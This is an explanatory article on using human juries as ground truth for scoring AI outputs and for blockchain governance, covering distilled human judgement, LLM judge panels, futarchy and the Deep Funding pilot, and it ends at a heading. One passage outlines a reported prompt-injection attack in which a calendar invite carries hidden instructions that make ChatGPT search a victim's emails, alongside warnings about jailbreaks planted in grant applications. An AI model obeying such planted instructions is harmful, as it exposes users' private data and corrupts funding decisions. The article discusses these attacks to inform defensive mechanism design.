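# Human juries as ground truth for judging AI outputs and decentralised governance proposals

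## What does it mean to use a human jury as ground truth?

In AI evaluation and blockchain governance, a human jury is a small panel of people who judge particular cases on behalf of a larger group. Designers propose juries when an AI system or an organisation has to make far more decisions than people can review. The AI system makes every decision, and the jury carefully examines a small share of them. The jury's verdicts become the ground truth, which means all other answers are judged against them, whether or not the verdicts are true.

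Imagine a foundation that has 10,000 grant applications and uses an AI system to score each one from 0 to 100. It funds every application that scores above 70. A village library's application scores 41, and the librarian objects that the system mistook a three-year budget for a one-year budget. The foundation picks five people at random from a pool of volunteers. They read the application, the score and the objection, and settle on a score of 74, so the library gets its grant.

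Sortition means choosing people for a task by lot. Its main attraction for juries is that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes this point about systems that draw a new group for every decision, and contrasts them with elected representatives, who stay in office long enough for others to influence them. The paper also notes that the group can be skewed because some people are more willing to serve than others, and that a small group may be unrepresentative by chance. A lottery doesn't have to give everyone the same chance. *Accord* (2026), a design for a blockchain court, weights the draw by the money each juror has deposited. Other juries use no lottery and consist of volunteers or people the organisers invited.

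### How cases reach a jury and what a verdict does

The library's case arrived through a dispute. Disputes send jurors to decisions that somebody already suspects are wrong, which makes good use of their time, but they mostly reveal mistakes that hurt the person complaining. An applicant with a weak proposal and a score of 95 has no reason to complain, and an applicant who cheats successfully will keep quiet too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, warned in September 2025 that if an AI hands out funding, people will plant jailbreaks (text that gets a model to drop its restrictions) and demands for money wherever they can, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*.

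A random spot check avoids this problem. The foundation picks, say, 100 of the 10,000 applications at random and sends them to jurors whether or not anyone has objected. If the jurors reject 12 of the scores, the foundation can estimate that about 12% of all its scores are wrong, give or take six percentage points. That would be roughly 1,200 wrong scores, of which the foundation has identified only 12.

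In Buterin's alternative to a single AI in charge, developers enter competing models in an open market, anyone may trigger a spot check, and a human jury assisted by language models evaluates the result. Statistically, a check that anyone can trigger is like a dispute. It can catch errors, including those made by someone cheating, provided that someone else has a reason to look. These checks can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the people who trigger them choose which cases are checked.

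In its narrowest use, a verdict overrules one output, so the library's score changes from 41 to 74 and the other 9,999 scores stand. A verdict can also be used to score the system that produced the output. The foundation compares the jurors' numbers with the system's on the same applications, then keeps the system, replaces it or adjusts what it pays the developer. The mechanisms Buterin calls "distilled human judgement" rely on this use. A jury answers a few questions, and its answers decide whose answers to a huge set will count. Developers can also train the model on verdicts so that it learns to imitate the jurors.

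A bad verdict that overrules one score wrongs one applicant, but a bad verdict in a training set can distort thousands of later scores. Developers also need to keep some verdicts out of training and use them for testing, because a model trained on the jurors' answers to the test cases will look better than it is.

### Facts, rules and values

The phrase "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s for measurements taken on the ground rather than from a distance. Machine learning developers borrowed it for the datasets they treat as correct when they train and test models. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every such dataset is the product of human choices. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, labelled from a field guide. Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and nobody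 can now tell from the data which ones those were. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. The researchers then cut the types to five and trained a new model, which reached 92%.

Someone makes the same sort of choice about which jurors to seat, what to show them and whether they answer with a number or with yes or no. Even so, some verdicts are more open to challenge than others, depending on the kind of question.

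Some questions of fact have an answer that can be checked. For example, a public register shows whether the library was a registered charity on the closing date. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a human label on such a question as a measurement, equal to the true answer plus an error. The error has three sources: the difficulty of the item, the person's lasting habits and knowledge, and passing conditions such as fatigue. Adding jurors tends to cancel out individual habits and tiredness, but it doesn't correct for an item that misleads everybody. If five jurors all misread the same confusing certificate, their verdict will be unanimous and wrong. A verdict on a question of fact is therefore evidence of the truth, sometimes strong evidence, and the register can overturn it.

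Applying a written rule is less clear-cut. Suppose the foundation pays for "equipment" and the library wants a van. The text limits what a jury can reasonably answer, and a jury that ignores a plain clause has made a mistake. But many clauses are not plain, and even when they are, experienced judges do not always follow them to the letter. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. Its formalism closely matched that of a group of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges. *Judge AI* concludes that whether this made the model a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old puzzles in legal theory.

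This is a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to use verdicts as ground truth. The model's strict rulings count as errors if the standard is the judges' rulings, but it is the judges who are in error if the standard is the text of the law. The foundation has to say beforehand which standard it will use.

Some questions call for a judgement of value, such as whether a village library deserves the money more than a youth orchestra. No register or clause settles such a question. For value-laden tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues drop the assumption of one true label and allow each person a true label of their own, so disagreement need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. If the foundation has announced that it will fund whatever a fairly drawn jury ranks highest, the jury's ranking is itself the standard, not just evidence of it, much as the winner of an election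 is whoever got the votes. People can still challenge how the jury reached its ranking, by showing that jurors took bribes or skipped the reading, or challenge the facts behind it, by showing that jurors wrongly believed the library had closed.

This holds only if the foundation has adopted such a rule. If it claims instead to follow the wishes of its whole community, a verdict is again evidence, this time of what the community thinks, and a jury of five is weak evidence. If 60% of a community prefers the library and 40% the orchestra, about a third of randomly drawn juries of five will still pick the orchestra.

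The people affected also have to accept the jury's authority, and choosing jurors by lottery does not guarantee that they will. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants strongly preferred expert panels to juries of ordinary users as judges of social media posts. The paper had predicted the opposite, because juries seemed more democratic. A quarter of participants valued the experts' training, and one objected that randomly chosen users "could be just about anybody".

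Most real decisions mix the three kinds of question. The library's score depends on its charity status, on the meaning of "equipment" and on how much a village library is worth to the people who pay for it. A jury's single score does not show which of these the jurors and the AI system disagreed about.

### Annotators, model panels and assemblies

Paid annotators, like jurors, read an item and give it a label. But a company hires annotators to label items in bulk, may throw the labels away, and owes applicants nothing as a result. Jurors decide for a group that has agreed to give their verdict some effect. Högberg and colleagues describe an early, influential case of annotation in which OpenAI used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3. The developers warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone the models would affect. The two roles can overlap, since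 a jury's verdict becomes an annotation once someone trains a model on it.

Despite its name, "jury learning" falls on the annotators' side of that line. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which a developer starts from a dataset that many people have labelled and decides how many jury seats go to labellers with particular characteristics. This makes explicit the choice of whose views count, which ordinary training leaves implicit. The software models each labeller, repeatedly fills the seats with suitable ones, predicts how each would label a new item and combines the predictions, without any person reading the item.

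Other "juries" contain no people. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used the word for a panel of smaller language models that grade the output of other models. Across six datasets, their panel judged better than one large model, at less than a seventh of the cost. The idea draws on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

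Language models do not err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent voters under the standard formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of voters and *r* is that correlation. The panel was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best single member. Independent voters with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

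Adding more models barely helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the spread of answers from 32 models with the spread of answers from people on similar tasks. The whole panel of models matched the human spread about as closely as two to four randomly drawn human answers would.

Human voters are not fully independent either. On the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at 5.79 votes for the main dataset, well above the models. In both studies, people's answers also define what counts as correct, so a "wrong" answer is one that disagrees with theirs. That standard is sensible if the aim is to stand in for a human jury, but it would not show that people beat models on a question with a checkable answer.

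Citizens' assemblies, whose members are often chosen by lot, usually advise on general rules. Organisations such as DemocracyNext want sortition and deliberation to underpin the governance of AI. A commentary in Fortune (2023) mentions forums in which Meta had 6,000 randomly selected users discuss how to regulate bullying in its virtual worlds. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues had 114 US internet users discuss how a language model should interpret a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The participants then voted on policies for future models, such as sticking more closely to specific facts or analysing the speakers' emotions. A jury would instead decide whether one finished description of the clip was acceptable, perhaps under a policy that such an assembly had written.

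### Token votes, and why their critics look to juries

Blockchain organisations turned to juries because they were dissatisfied with voting. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that can run programs. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that holds money and makes decisions through rules in such programs. Most DAOs use token voting, in which each unit of a tradable token carries one vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens to company shares. Anyone can buy them, and whoever buys more has more say. Unlike a jury, a token vote lets every holder vote on every proposal and gives larger holders more votes.

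On January 19, 2026, Buterin called for "different and better" DAOs. He said the usual kind, a treasury controlled by token voters, is "inefficient, vulnerable to capture" and fails to cure the weaknesses of human politics, according to Cryptonewz's *Decentralized autonomous organizations need a rethink, Ethereum co-founder says* (2026). He also said that people asked to decide something every week are excited for the first month, then stop taking part, and then stop keeping informed, as quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). Since at least 2024, he had argued that DAOs have too many decisions to make and most members won't take part in most of them, so members delegate their votes, which concentrates power in a few people.

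The data support him on turnout and concentration. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs and found that, in the median one, votes on recent proposals amounted to about 4.3% of all tokens. That figure somewhat overstates voter apathy, because many DAOs keep a good part of their tokens in their own treasuries, and those tokens should not be voted. Concentration is harder to explain away. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated voting power, and the ten largest held about 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where it could be calculated, the largest delegate alone could meet the quorum, the minimum vote that makes a decision valid. Madhwal and colleagues caution that this shows what large delegates could do and does not prove that they collude or have captured anything.

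A jury answers the complaint about attention because five people study a proposal so that other members don't have to. It answers the complaint about wealth only if seats do not go to the biggest token holders. In February 2026 Buterin proposed another remedy, in which a personal AI model would vote for each member on the "many thousands of decisions" a DAO faces, according to a report on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC.

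The January criticism also covered oracles, the mechanisms that supply blockchain programs with facts they cannot access themselves, such as a price or the result of an election. Some oracles let token holders vote on the answer, and Buterin objects that attacking one can never cost more than all its tokens are worth. If the tokens are worth $50 million in total and contracts worth $200 million depend on the answer, an attacker could profit by buying enough tokens to control the vote.

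A jury can serve as an oracle. *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would use a network of people this way for DAOs that fund things like animal shelters, where a fraudster could buy enough votes to send money to a shelter that does not exist. Whether the shelter exists is a question of fact, so a visit would expose a false verdict, but a visit can't settle whether it deserves the money more than the shelter in the next town, because that is a question of value.

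## How can a few hundred verdicts steer a million AI decisions?

A jury that examines a few hundred cases can influence a million decisions if the decision-makers cannot tell in advance which cases it will examine, and if they earn more when their answers match the jury's. They then have a reason to predict the jury's answer in every case.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a version of this for lawsuits in *Double or Nothing Lawsuits* (1997). If a neighbour's loud party does $50 worth of damage, hardly anyone would go to court over it. Hanson would let the victim gamble the claim, double or nothing, as many times as they like. After ten gambles, the claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being worth $51,200, which is enough to justify a trial, and is otherwise worth nothing. A neighbour who is in the wrong still loses $50 on average, so they have a reason to settle or turn the music down,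 even though the court hears only about one such case in a thousand.

Hearing few cases also leaves more money for each one. In Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Hanson imagines neglected authors paying future historians to judge their work. If each author pays $10, the money grows at 3% a year for a century, and the historians judge a random 1% of the works, they can spend about $20,000 on each work they judge. People bet on what the historians would say, and the betting odds immediately give every author an estimate of the verdict.

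Vitalik Buterin (2015) applied the idea to online moderation in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, proposing a site like Reddit where upvotes and downvotes are bets. For 99% of comments, the bets would only affect how prominently the comment appears. The other 1% would go to a panel, which might include the whole community, and the panel's vote would decide who wins the bets. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) suggested training a machine learning model to predict a trusted moderator's judgements instead.

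In a later version, Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), the judge is a slow moderator called Doug, who may have time for less than 0.01% of posts. Bettors get their money back on every post Doug doesn't judge, so each bet is worth almost nothing. Someone who stands to win $5 if Doug judges a post can expect to make a twentieth of a cent from it. Across a million posts that adds up to $500, which might interest someone with a good computer program but not someone who has to read the posts. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor saw a similar problem in law professor Michael Abramowicz's plan to replace some small-claims cases with prediction markets, and was fairly sure that the subsidies needed to attract traders would far exceed what the courts cost now.

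In November 2024, Buterin used the term "info finance" for a discipline in which you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market to get that information from the participants, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024). He proposed using AI traders in these markets, and expects them to produce fairly good information even with $10 of volume, because they can study questions too small to be worth a person's time.

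In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin credits Hanson with the core mechanism. A community has a trusted decision procedure that is slow and expensive. For each decision, it opens a market on what the procedure would decide, but it runs the procedure perhaps 0.01% of the time, or 100 times in a million. It can choose those cases at random, by how much people have bet, or by some combination of the two. For the rest, it can cancel the trades, pay everyone nothing, or treat a price close to 0 or 1 as the answer. Buterin calls the result a "distilled" version of the procedure, borrowing the AI term for training a small model to imitate a large one.

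### Distilled human judgement, step by step

Buterin's February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* describes a form of distilled human judgement in which participants answer all the questions at once instead of betting on them one by one. Suppose the foundation from the earlier example wants to divide a fund among its 10,000 applicants.

The organisers first fix the set of questions. Here, each question is how many times more money one applicant deserves than another. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so people can't compare them all.

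Anyone may then submit a list of every applicant's share of the fund, with the shares adding up to 1. An entrant can use an AI model, a spreadsheet or their own opinions. Each list contains an answer to all 50 million questions, because dividing one applicant's share by another's gives the ratio between them.

After the deadline, the organisers draw a few hundred pairs of applications at random and give them to jurors. A juror reads both and says, for example, that the second deserves four times as much as the first. The method works the same way whether the organisers drew the jurors by lot or invited them.

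The organisers then score each list by adding up a penalty for every verdict:

Σ (log *x*<sub>B</sub> − log *x*<sub>A</sub> − log *r*)²

Here *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the shares that the list gives to applicants A and B, and *r* is the juror's ratio of B to A. A list that matches the juror's ratio exactly gets a penalty of zero for that verdict. Because of the logarithms, the penalty depends on the factor by which a list's ratio is wrong. If the juror's ratio is 4, lists with ratios of 2 and 8 are both wrong by a factor of two and get the same penalty.

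Next, the organisers look for the weighted average of the lists that has the lowest total penalty, with the weights adding up to 100%. Applicants receive money according to the shares in this combined list. Entrants split a separate prize in proportion to their lists' weights.

Suppose the only two applicants are the youth orchestra (A) and the village library (B), and a juror says the library deserves four times as much. Two entrants have submitted lists. The penalties below use natural logarithms.

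| | Orchestra (A) | Library (B) | B divided by A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.48 |
| List 2 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Half of each | 2/9 | 7/9 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| 40% list 1, 60% list 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4 | 0 |

The mix of 40% and 60% matches the juror exactly. The orchestra gets 20% of the fund and the library gets 80%, and the entrants split the prize 40 to 60.

The two entrants get different amounts even though their lists are equally far from the verdict, because the prize depends on what each list contributes to the mix. If both lists had been too low, with ratios of 2 and 3, the entrant with the ratio of 3 would have won the whole prize, because adding any of the other list would have made the mix worse.

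The formula also has to handle disagreement between jurors. If one juror says the library deserves 4 times as much and another says 9 times, the ratio with the lowest total penalty is 6, the geometric mean. Large errors are penalised heavily. A list that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 on one pair gets about the same penalty as one that is wrong by a factor of two on 100 pairs. But a juror can't say that an applicant deserves nothing, because zero has no logarithm. The organisers need a minimum share or a separate way to reject fraudulent applications.

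### Why a few hundred verdicts can be enough

The verdicts only have to show which lists, or which mix of lists, come closest to the jurors' views. The accuracy of that comparison depends on the number of verdicts and hardly at all on the number of decisions. Suppose one AI model agrees with the jury on 85% of 300 random cases and another agrees on 75%. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, whether the models go on to make 10,000 decisions or a million. But 300 cases would be too few to reliably tell a model at 85% from one at 83%.

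A large contest needs more verdicts because some entrants will be lucky. If 1,000 entrants each had an 80% chance of agreeing with the jury on each case, independently of the others, the luckiest would agree on about 87% of the 300 cases. With that many lists to choose from, the organisers could also find a mix that fits the jurors' answers by chance but does badly on everything else. They can check for this by choosing the weights with some of the verdicts and testing the mix on the rest.

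### Should the foundation appoint one AI instead?

The main argument for an open contest between models is credible neutrality, which means that people can see from a mechanism's rules that it doesn't favour anyone in particular. It would be simpler for the foundation to pick one good model to divide the money, but whoever trained that model, wrote its instructions or decided when to update it could tilt the results, and a rejected applicant would have to trust that nobody had. An open contest scores every entrant with the same formula, and a better model can displace an older one without the foundation choosing between them.

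Buterin added a practical argument in September 2025, when he warned about applicants who plant jailbreaks. He was responding to EdisonWatch founder Eito Miyamura, who had shown how to steal private emails through ChatGPT, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025). The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the victim asks ChatGPT to look at the calendar, it reads the instructions and searches the victim's emails. An applicant for funding could similarly hide instructions in a grant application. If everyone knows which model will read it, the applicant can test different instructions on that model until some work.

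In a contest, when a trick in an application fools one entrant's model, an entrant who scores the application sensibly will do better if the jury looks at it. That protection is weaker if most entrants build on the same few models. Kohli found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a text that fools one may well fool most entrants' models.

Sreeram Kannan, founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, raised a different objection to Buterin's post. Markets need a known outcome to settle bets, and Kannan pointed out that the question of what is best to fund has no correct answer, even in the future. Distilled human judgement avoids this problem by scoring entrants against the jury's verdicts. But this changes the question to what the jurors would say, which is the right question only if the foundation has promised to follow its jury.

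Kannan also expected developers to fix jailbreaks fairly quickly. Even if they did, applicants could still write whatever an appointed model tends to like, and the foundation would have to defend its choice of model. Buterin also raised a broader objection in 2026, when he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian and said it "leads to slop when AI is weak", according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

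However, the contest is neutral only between entrants. The organisers still write the questions, choose the jurors and run the draw. An organiser who wanted the orchestra to win could fill the jury with musicians, and the best entrants would learn to predict what musicians like. Abramowicz argued that people who judge a prediction market after the decision should face less political pressure, because influencing them can no longer change the decision. In *Predictocracy (part 1)* (2008), Bayesian Investor expected this to work in some cases, but thought that in many others the evaluator would effectively be part of the interest group. An open contest doesn't solve that problem, and it gives a biased jury more influence by extending its preferences to thousands of cases it never sees.

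### What the sample misses

The sampled cases have to represent all the others, so they are drawn at random after the deadline. If jurors compared only well-known applicants, they could answer more quickly, but entrants would have no reason to take care over the obscure ones. Even with a random draw, 300 pairs contain at most 600 applicants, so at least 9,400 of the foundation's 10,000 are never judged. Their grants depend on the assumption that lists which are accurate for the judged applicants are also accurate for the rest.

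Entrants may also learn the jurors' quirks. If jurors tend to give higher marks to applications in polished English, an entrant who adds a bonus for polished English will beat one who doesn't, and the bonus will then affect every applicant. The rules allow this, since the contest pays people to predict the jurors. Buterin saw the difficulty in 2018 and recommended the Doug scheme only for posts that were clearly spam, scams or otherwise malicious. On more subjective matters, he wanted a vote to measure the community's own opinion, not its guess about a moderator's. By November 2024 he was suggesting distilled human judgement for funding public goods, which is much more subjective than identifying spam.

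Jurors could also profit from their own verdicts. Doug could bet on a post and then rule in favour of the bet. This is one reason Buterin wanted to replace a single moderator with a group, which would find it harder to coordinate. In a contest, a juror could tell a friend which answers to submit. Closing entries before drawing the cases prevents the simplest leaks, but jurors whose names are public can still tell a friend their general views.

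Rare cases are the hardest to cover. Suppose someone invents a new kind of fraud that appears in 100 out of a million applications. A random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of those 100, so an entrant whose model misses all of them will most likely lose nothing.

Sampling unevenly can catch more of these cases. *Scaling prediction markets with meta markets* suggests choosing cases more often when their outcome is uncertain, and Buterin's 2018 design can favour posts that attract larger bets. *Venire* (2024) presents a machine learning system that sends moderation cases to a panel when it predicts the panel would be divided. Moderators expected it to help them find disagreements they were missing. Organisers who use such a sample to score entrants have to correct for the uneven draw, for instance by giving a case that was ten times as likely to be chosen a tenth of the usual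 weight. A model trained on past disagreements may also miss a new kind of fraud, because the fraudulent application looks like an ordinary good one.

### Challenges and copies

People who spot a gamed answer could instead force the jury to look at it. A challenger would name the case and put down a deposit. If the jury agreed that the answer was wrong, the challenger would get the deposit back with a reward, and the verdict would count against every list that had made the mistake. If the jury disagreed, the challenger would lose the deposit. With a $100 deposit and a $400 reward, a challenge is worth making when the challenger thinks it has more than a 20% chance of success. A higher deposit discourages frivolous challenges but also deters people who are right but can't afford to lose the money.

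If there were too many challenges for the jury to hear, the organisers could borrow from Overcoming Bias' *Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law*, Hanson's later version of the lawsuit idea. For example, if someone claims $100 for a scratched car door, both sides deposit at least $100. A lottery then wipes out both deposits 999 times in 1,000. Otherwise it multiplies them by 1,000 and the case goes to trial. A driver who caused the damage then owes $100,000, as does a claimant whose claim the court finds frivolous. The party in the wrong loses about $100 on average, and the court hears only one dispute in 1,000.

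Two developers who replied to Buterin's 2018 proposal had built prototypes with some of these features. In one, bettors predict whether a group's moderator will accept a post, and anyone can then challenge the predicted outcome. Each new challenger must bet twice as much as the last, and the moderator decides only if the challenges reach a set limit. The other prototype ran as an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ethtrader, where a post disappeared if the bets stayed against it for an hour. Its developer expected that people would have little incentive to report spam. Most posts that people bet against would be plain spam, which nobody would defend, so the person who reported it would have no opposing bet to win and would still pay a transaction fee. The developer suggested a common fund to cover such costs. A foundation that relied on challenges would also need to pay people enough to look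 for fraud.

Challengers also need some idea of where to look. When two good lists give an applicant very different shares, at least one list is wrong, and a computer can easily find the disagreement. If an application misleads every model in the same way, the lists will agree and comparing them won't reveal the error.

If the foundation paid every entrant according to their own accuracy, someone could submit the same list under 50 names and collect 50 payments. The mixing rule prevents this. Fifty copies of list 2 improve the mix no more than one copy does, so together they still earn 60% of the prize. But the formula doesn't determine how to divide that 60% between the original author and someone who copied the list. The organisers can keep entries secret until the deadline or give the whole amount to whoever submitted first. Near-copies are harder to handle, because small random changes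 may, by chance, make a copy fit the jurors' answers slightly better than the original.

### How futarchy differs

Hanson's best-known proposal, futarchy, also combines bets with people's preferences. Under futarchy, "voters would say what we want, but speculators would say how to get it" (Hanson, 2013, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*). The voters choose a measure of success, and speculators bet on how each policy would affect it.

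*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives an example in which the policy is a bank bailout and the measure is the country's GDP ten years from now. Traders in one market price GDP at $24.94 trillion if the bailout goes ahead, and traders in another price it at $26.20 trillion if it doesn't. The government therefore lets the banks fail and cancels all trades in the first market. Ten years later, traders in the second market are paid according to the actual GDP.

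Futarchy has the advantage of being settled by real-world outcomes rather than by a panel, so a trader can profit from knowing something that nobody else knows. In distilled human judgement, an entrant who discovers that the library's roof is about to collapse gains nothing unless the jurors would find out too.

But futarchy works badly for small decisions. Buterin imagines a company that uses it to decide how much its chief executive is worth. An analyst expects the share price to be $7.20 in a year, give or take $2.50, and thinks the chief executive adds about 8 cents to it. The analyst may be right about the 8 cents and still lose money because the price moved for some other reason. A single grant to a village library would have even less effect on any national statistic. A juror, though, can read the library's application and give an answer within days.

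Futarchy also needs a single number to measure what people want, and Buterin notes that people may disagree about that number as much as they disagree about policy. Someone who wants a harmful policy could lobby to have the measure include something the policy is sure to increase. Jurors can weigh several considerations without a formula, though this makes their verdicts harder to predict and check.

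In February 2026 Buterin described a general pattern that fits both approaches. He expects most future blockchain mechanisms to combine something like a prediction market with a "capture-resistant, non-financialized preference-setting gadget", as quoted in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026). Anyone can take part in the market and make or lose money. The preference-setting body decides what the community wants and judges how well the market has delivered it. Buterin would not let token holders fill this role, partly because they don't represent a range of views. He wants the body's members to vote anonymously, using a system such as MACI, which encrypts votes so that members can't prove to a briber how they voted.

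His example is a scheme to find good writers and artists. Each creator issues a token and applies to join a DAO of up to about 200 members, who vote on whom to admit and expel. When the DAO admits a creator, it can buy some of the creator's tokens and destroy them, which should raise the price of the rest. Speculators therefore have a reason to look for creators the members haven't heard of yet but will like. Because members choose who joins, a faction that gained a majority could keep it by admitting only its friends.

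## What happened when Deep Funding tried it?

Deep Funding is the fullest trial so far of distilled human judgement. Buterin introduced it to divide money among the open-source projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on, from the clients (the programs that run the network) to small, little-known code libraries. A jury compares some of these projects, and developers compete to predict how it would judge the rest.

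Ordinary grant programmes are bad at dividing money between projects. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, mention a grant round that gave Grow the Pie, an analytics dashboard, the same amount as Protocol Guild, which covers all of Ethereum's clients. They accept that equal amounts might make sense for small one-off grants, but not for millions of dollars in recurring funding. Owocki (2026), in *Deep Funding*, writes that large groups of evaluators encourage public campaigning and small groups encourage private lobbying.

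The pilot had a $250,000 budget. Owocki says $170,000 was for the software projects, $40,000 for the models that best matched the jury and $40,000 for interesting open-source entries. In the contest's forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the organisers offered $30,000 to model builders, who had to explain their methods, and $20,000 to people who improved the contest's design.

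The task shrank over time. Owocki puts the number of dependencies at roughly 40,000, while Deep Funding asked contestants on its website for 15,000 weights. The later Gitcoin round covered 98 core repositories (a repository is the online folder that holds a project's code) and 3,677 links between those repositories and the software they use.

### How credit flows through the graph

The organisers draw the software as a graph, with Ethereum at the top, the core projects below it and their dependencies below them. Each core project gets a share of the credit for Ethereum, keeps part of it for its own work and passes the rest to its dependencies. Yeung and colleagues use the term "originality score" for the fraction a project keeps. They suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2, because its developers built it on Chromium, and the programming language Solidity 0.8, because it aims to depend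 on little else.

A library can receive credit from several projects. In Buterin's example, there are two paths to the same recipient:

0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.047

On the first path, a project gets 20.5% of the credit for Ethereum and passes on 60% of it, and the recipient gets 17.3% of that. On the second path, a project gets 19.5% and passes on 64.8%, and the recipient gets 20.1% of that. The paths give the recipient about 2.1% and 2.5% of the credit for Ethereum, which add up to about 4.7% before rounding, or roughly $7,900 of the pilot's $170,000.

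An error anywhere along a path affects the payment. If the first project should have passed on 30% instead of 60%, the recipient receives twice what it should from that path.

### What the first jurors did

The pilot's jurors were volunteer experts who joined by invitation, not a random sample of the public or even of Ethereum users. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg describes a curated list of named community members whom the organisers recruited through a lot of personal outreach.

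Each juror saw two repositories, chose the more valuable one and said how many times more valuable it was. The organisers preferred these pairwise comparisons because it is hard to divide 100% of the credit among dozens of projects at once.

A volunteer who had helped design this process analysed 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 24, 2024 and March 31, 2025. When two jurors judged the same pair of core projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with 89% for dependencies. Dependencies vary more, and it is easier to choose between a vital library and a minor utility than between two leading clients.

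These percentages come from only 60 core pairs and 28 dependency pairs, though the analyst concluded that pairwise methods were ready for wider use. The 63% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and jurors who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time. If each pair has a prevailing view and all jurors are equally likely to share it, 63% agreement means each juror shares it about three times in four.

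The organisers had also disagreed about whether a comparison should take a few seconds or as long as ten minutes. Jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies, and the analyst found little evidence that longer thinking improved their decisions. These times are rough because they are the gaps between votes, which include typing. With no answer key, the analyst could see whether slower jurors answered differently but not whether they were right more often. On dependencies, the juror who took longer typically gave the smaller ratio.

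Smaller ratios may have been an improvement. Niemerg analysed the trial data separately and found that the median juror's ratio was 5, while the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors were overestimating differences by a factor of about three, partly because they had no idea what ratio was reasonable.

Disagreement between jurors probably explains some of that gap, though. Imagine that six of ten jurors favour one project by a factor of five, and the other four favour the second project by the same factor. Under the squared-logarithm rule from the previous section, the best-fitting ratio is about 1.4, even if every juror reported their opinion accurately. Niemerg found that jurors disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time, close to the 37% in the other analysis.

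The two analyses count jurors and votes differently. Niemerg gives about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, which is fewer jurors than the 51 reported for a shorter period. The figure of 51 adds 30 people who judged core projects to 21 who judged dependencies, and may count some people twice. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a post by the operators of the later round, puts the total at 700. A reply below the post mentions 628 public comparisons, 407 for training and public testing and the rest for the final ranking.

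With so few comparisons, one juror could have a large effect. One rated Solidity 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in Solidity. Niemerg reports that after the organisers combined this rating with all the others, Solidity received roughly 25% of the funding. The juror may only have meant "much more", and nothing on the screen showed how the number would affect the result. A contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* left out each juror's answers in turn to see how the weights changed. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2% of the data, changed the weights by an average of 34%. For the next most influential juror, the change was about 5%.

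Organisers can limit such effects by using Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size, so an extreme verdict has less influence. Yeung and colleagues chose it for their prediction market but kept the squared rule for the model contest, so the same verdicts could produce two different sets of weights. A participant in the contest and the market, whose notes are also titled *Deep Funding*, reports that Huber loss gave 30% of the weight to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents in which developers propose changes to Ethereum. Jurors did not find weights on that scale reasonable. The participant wants a clearer process for deciding who chooses the formula and why.

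### From a contest to a market

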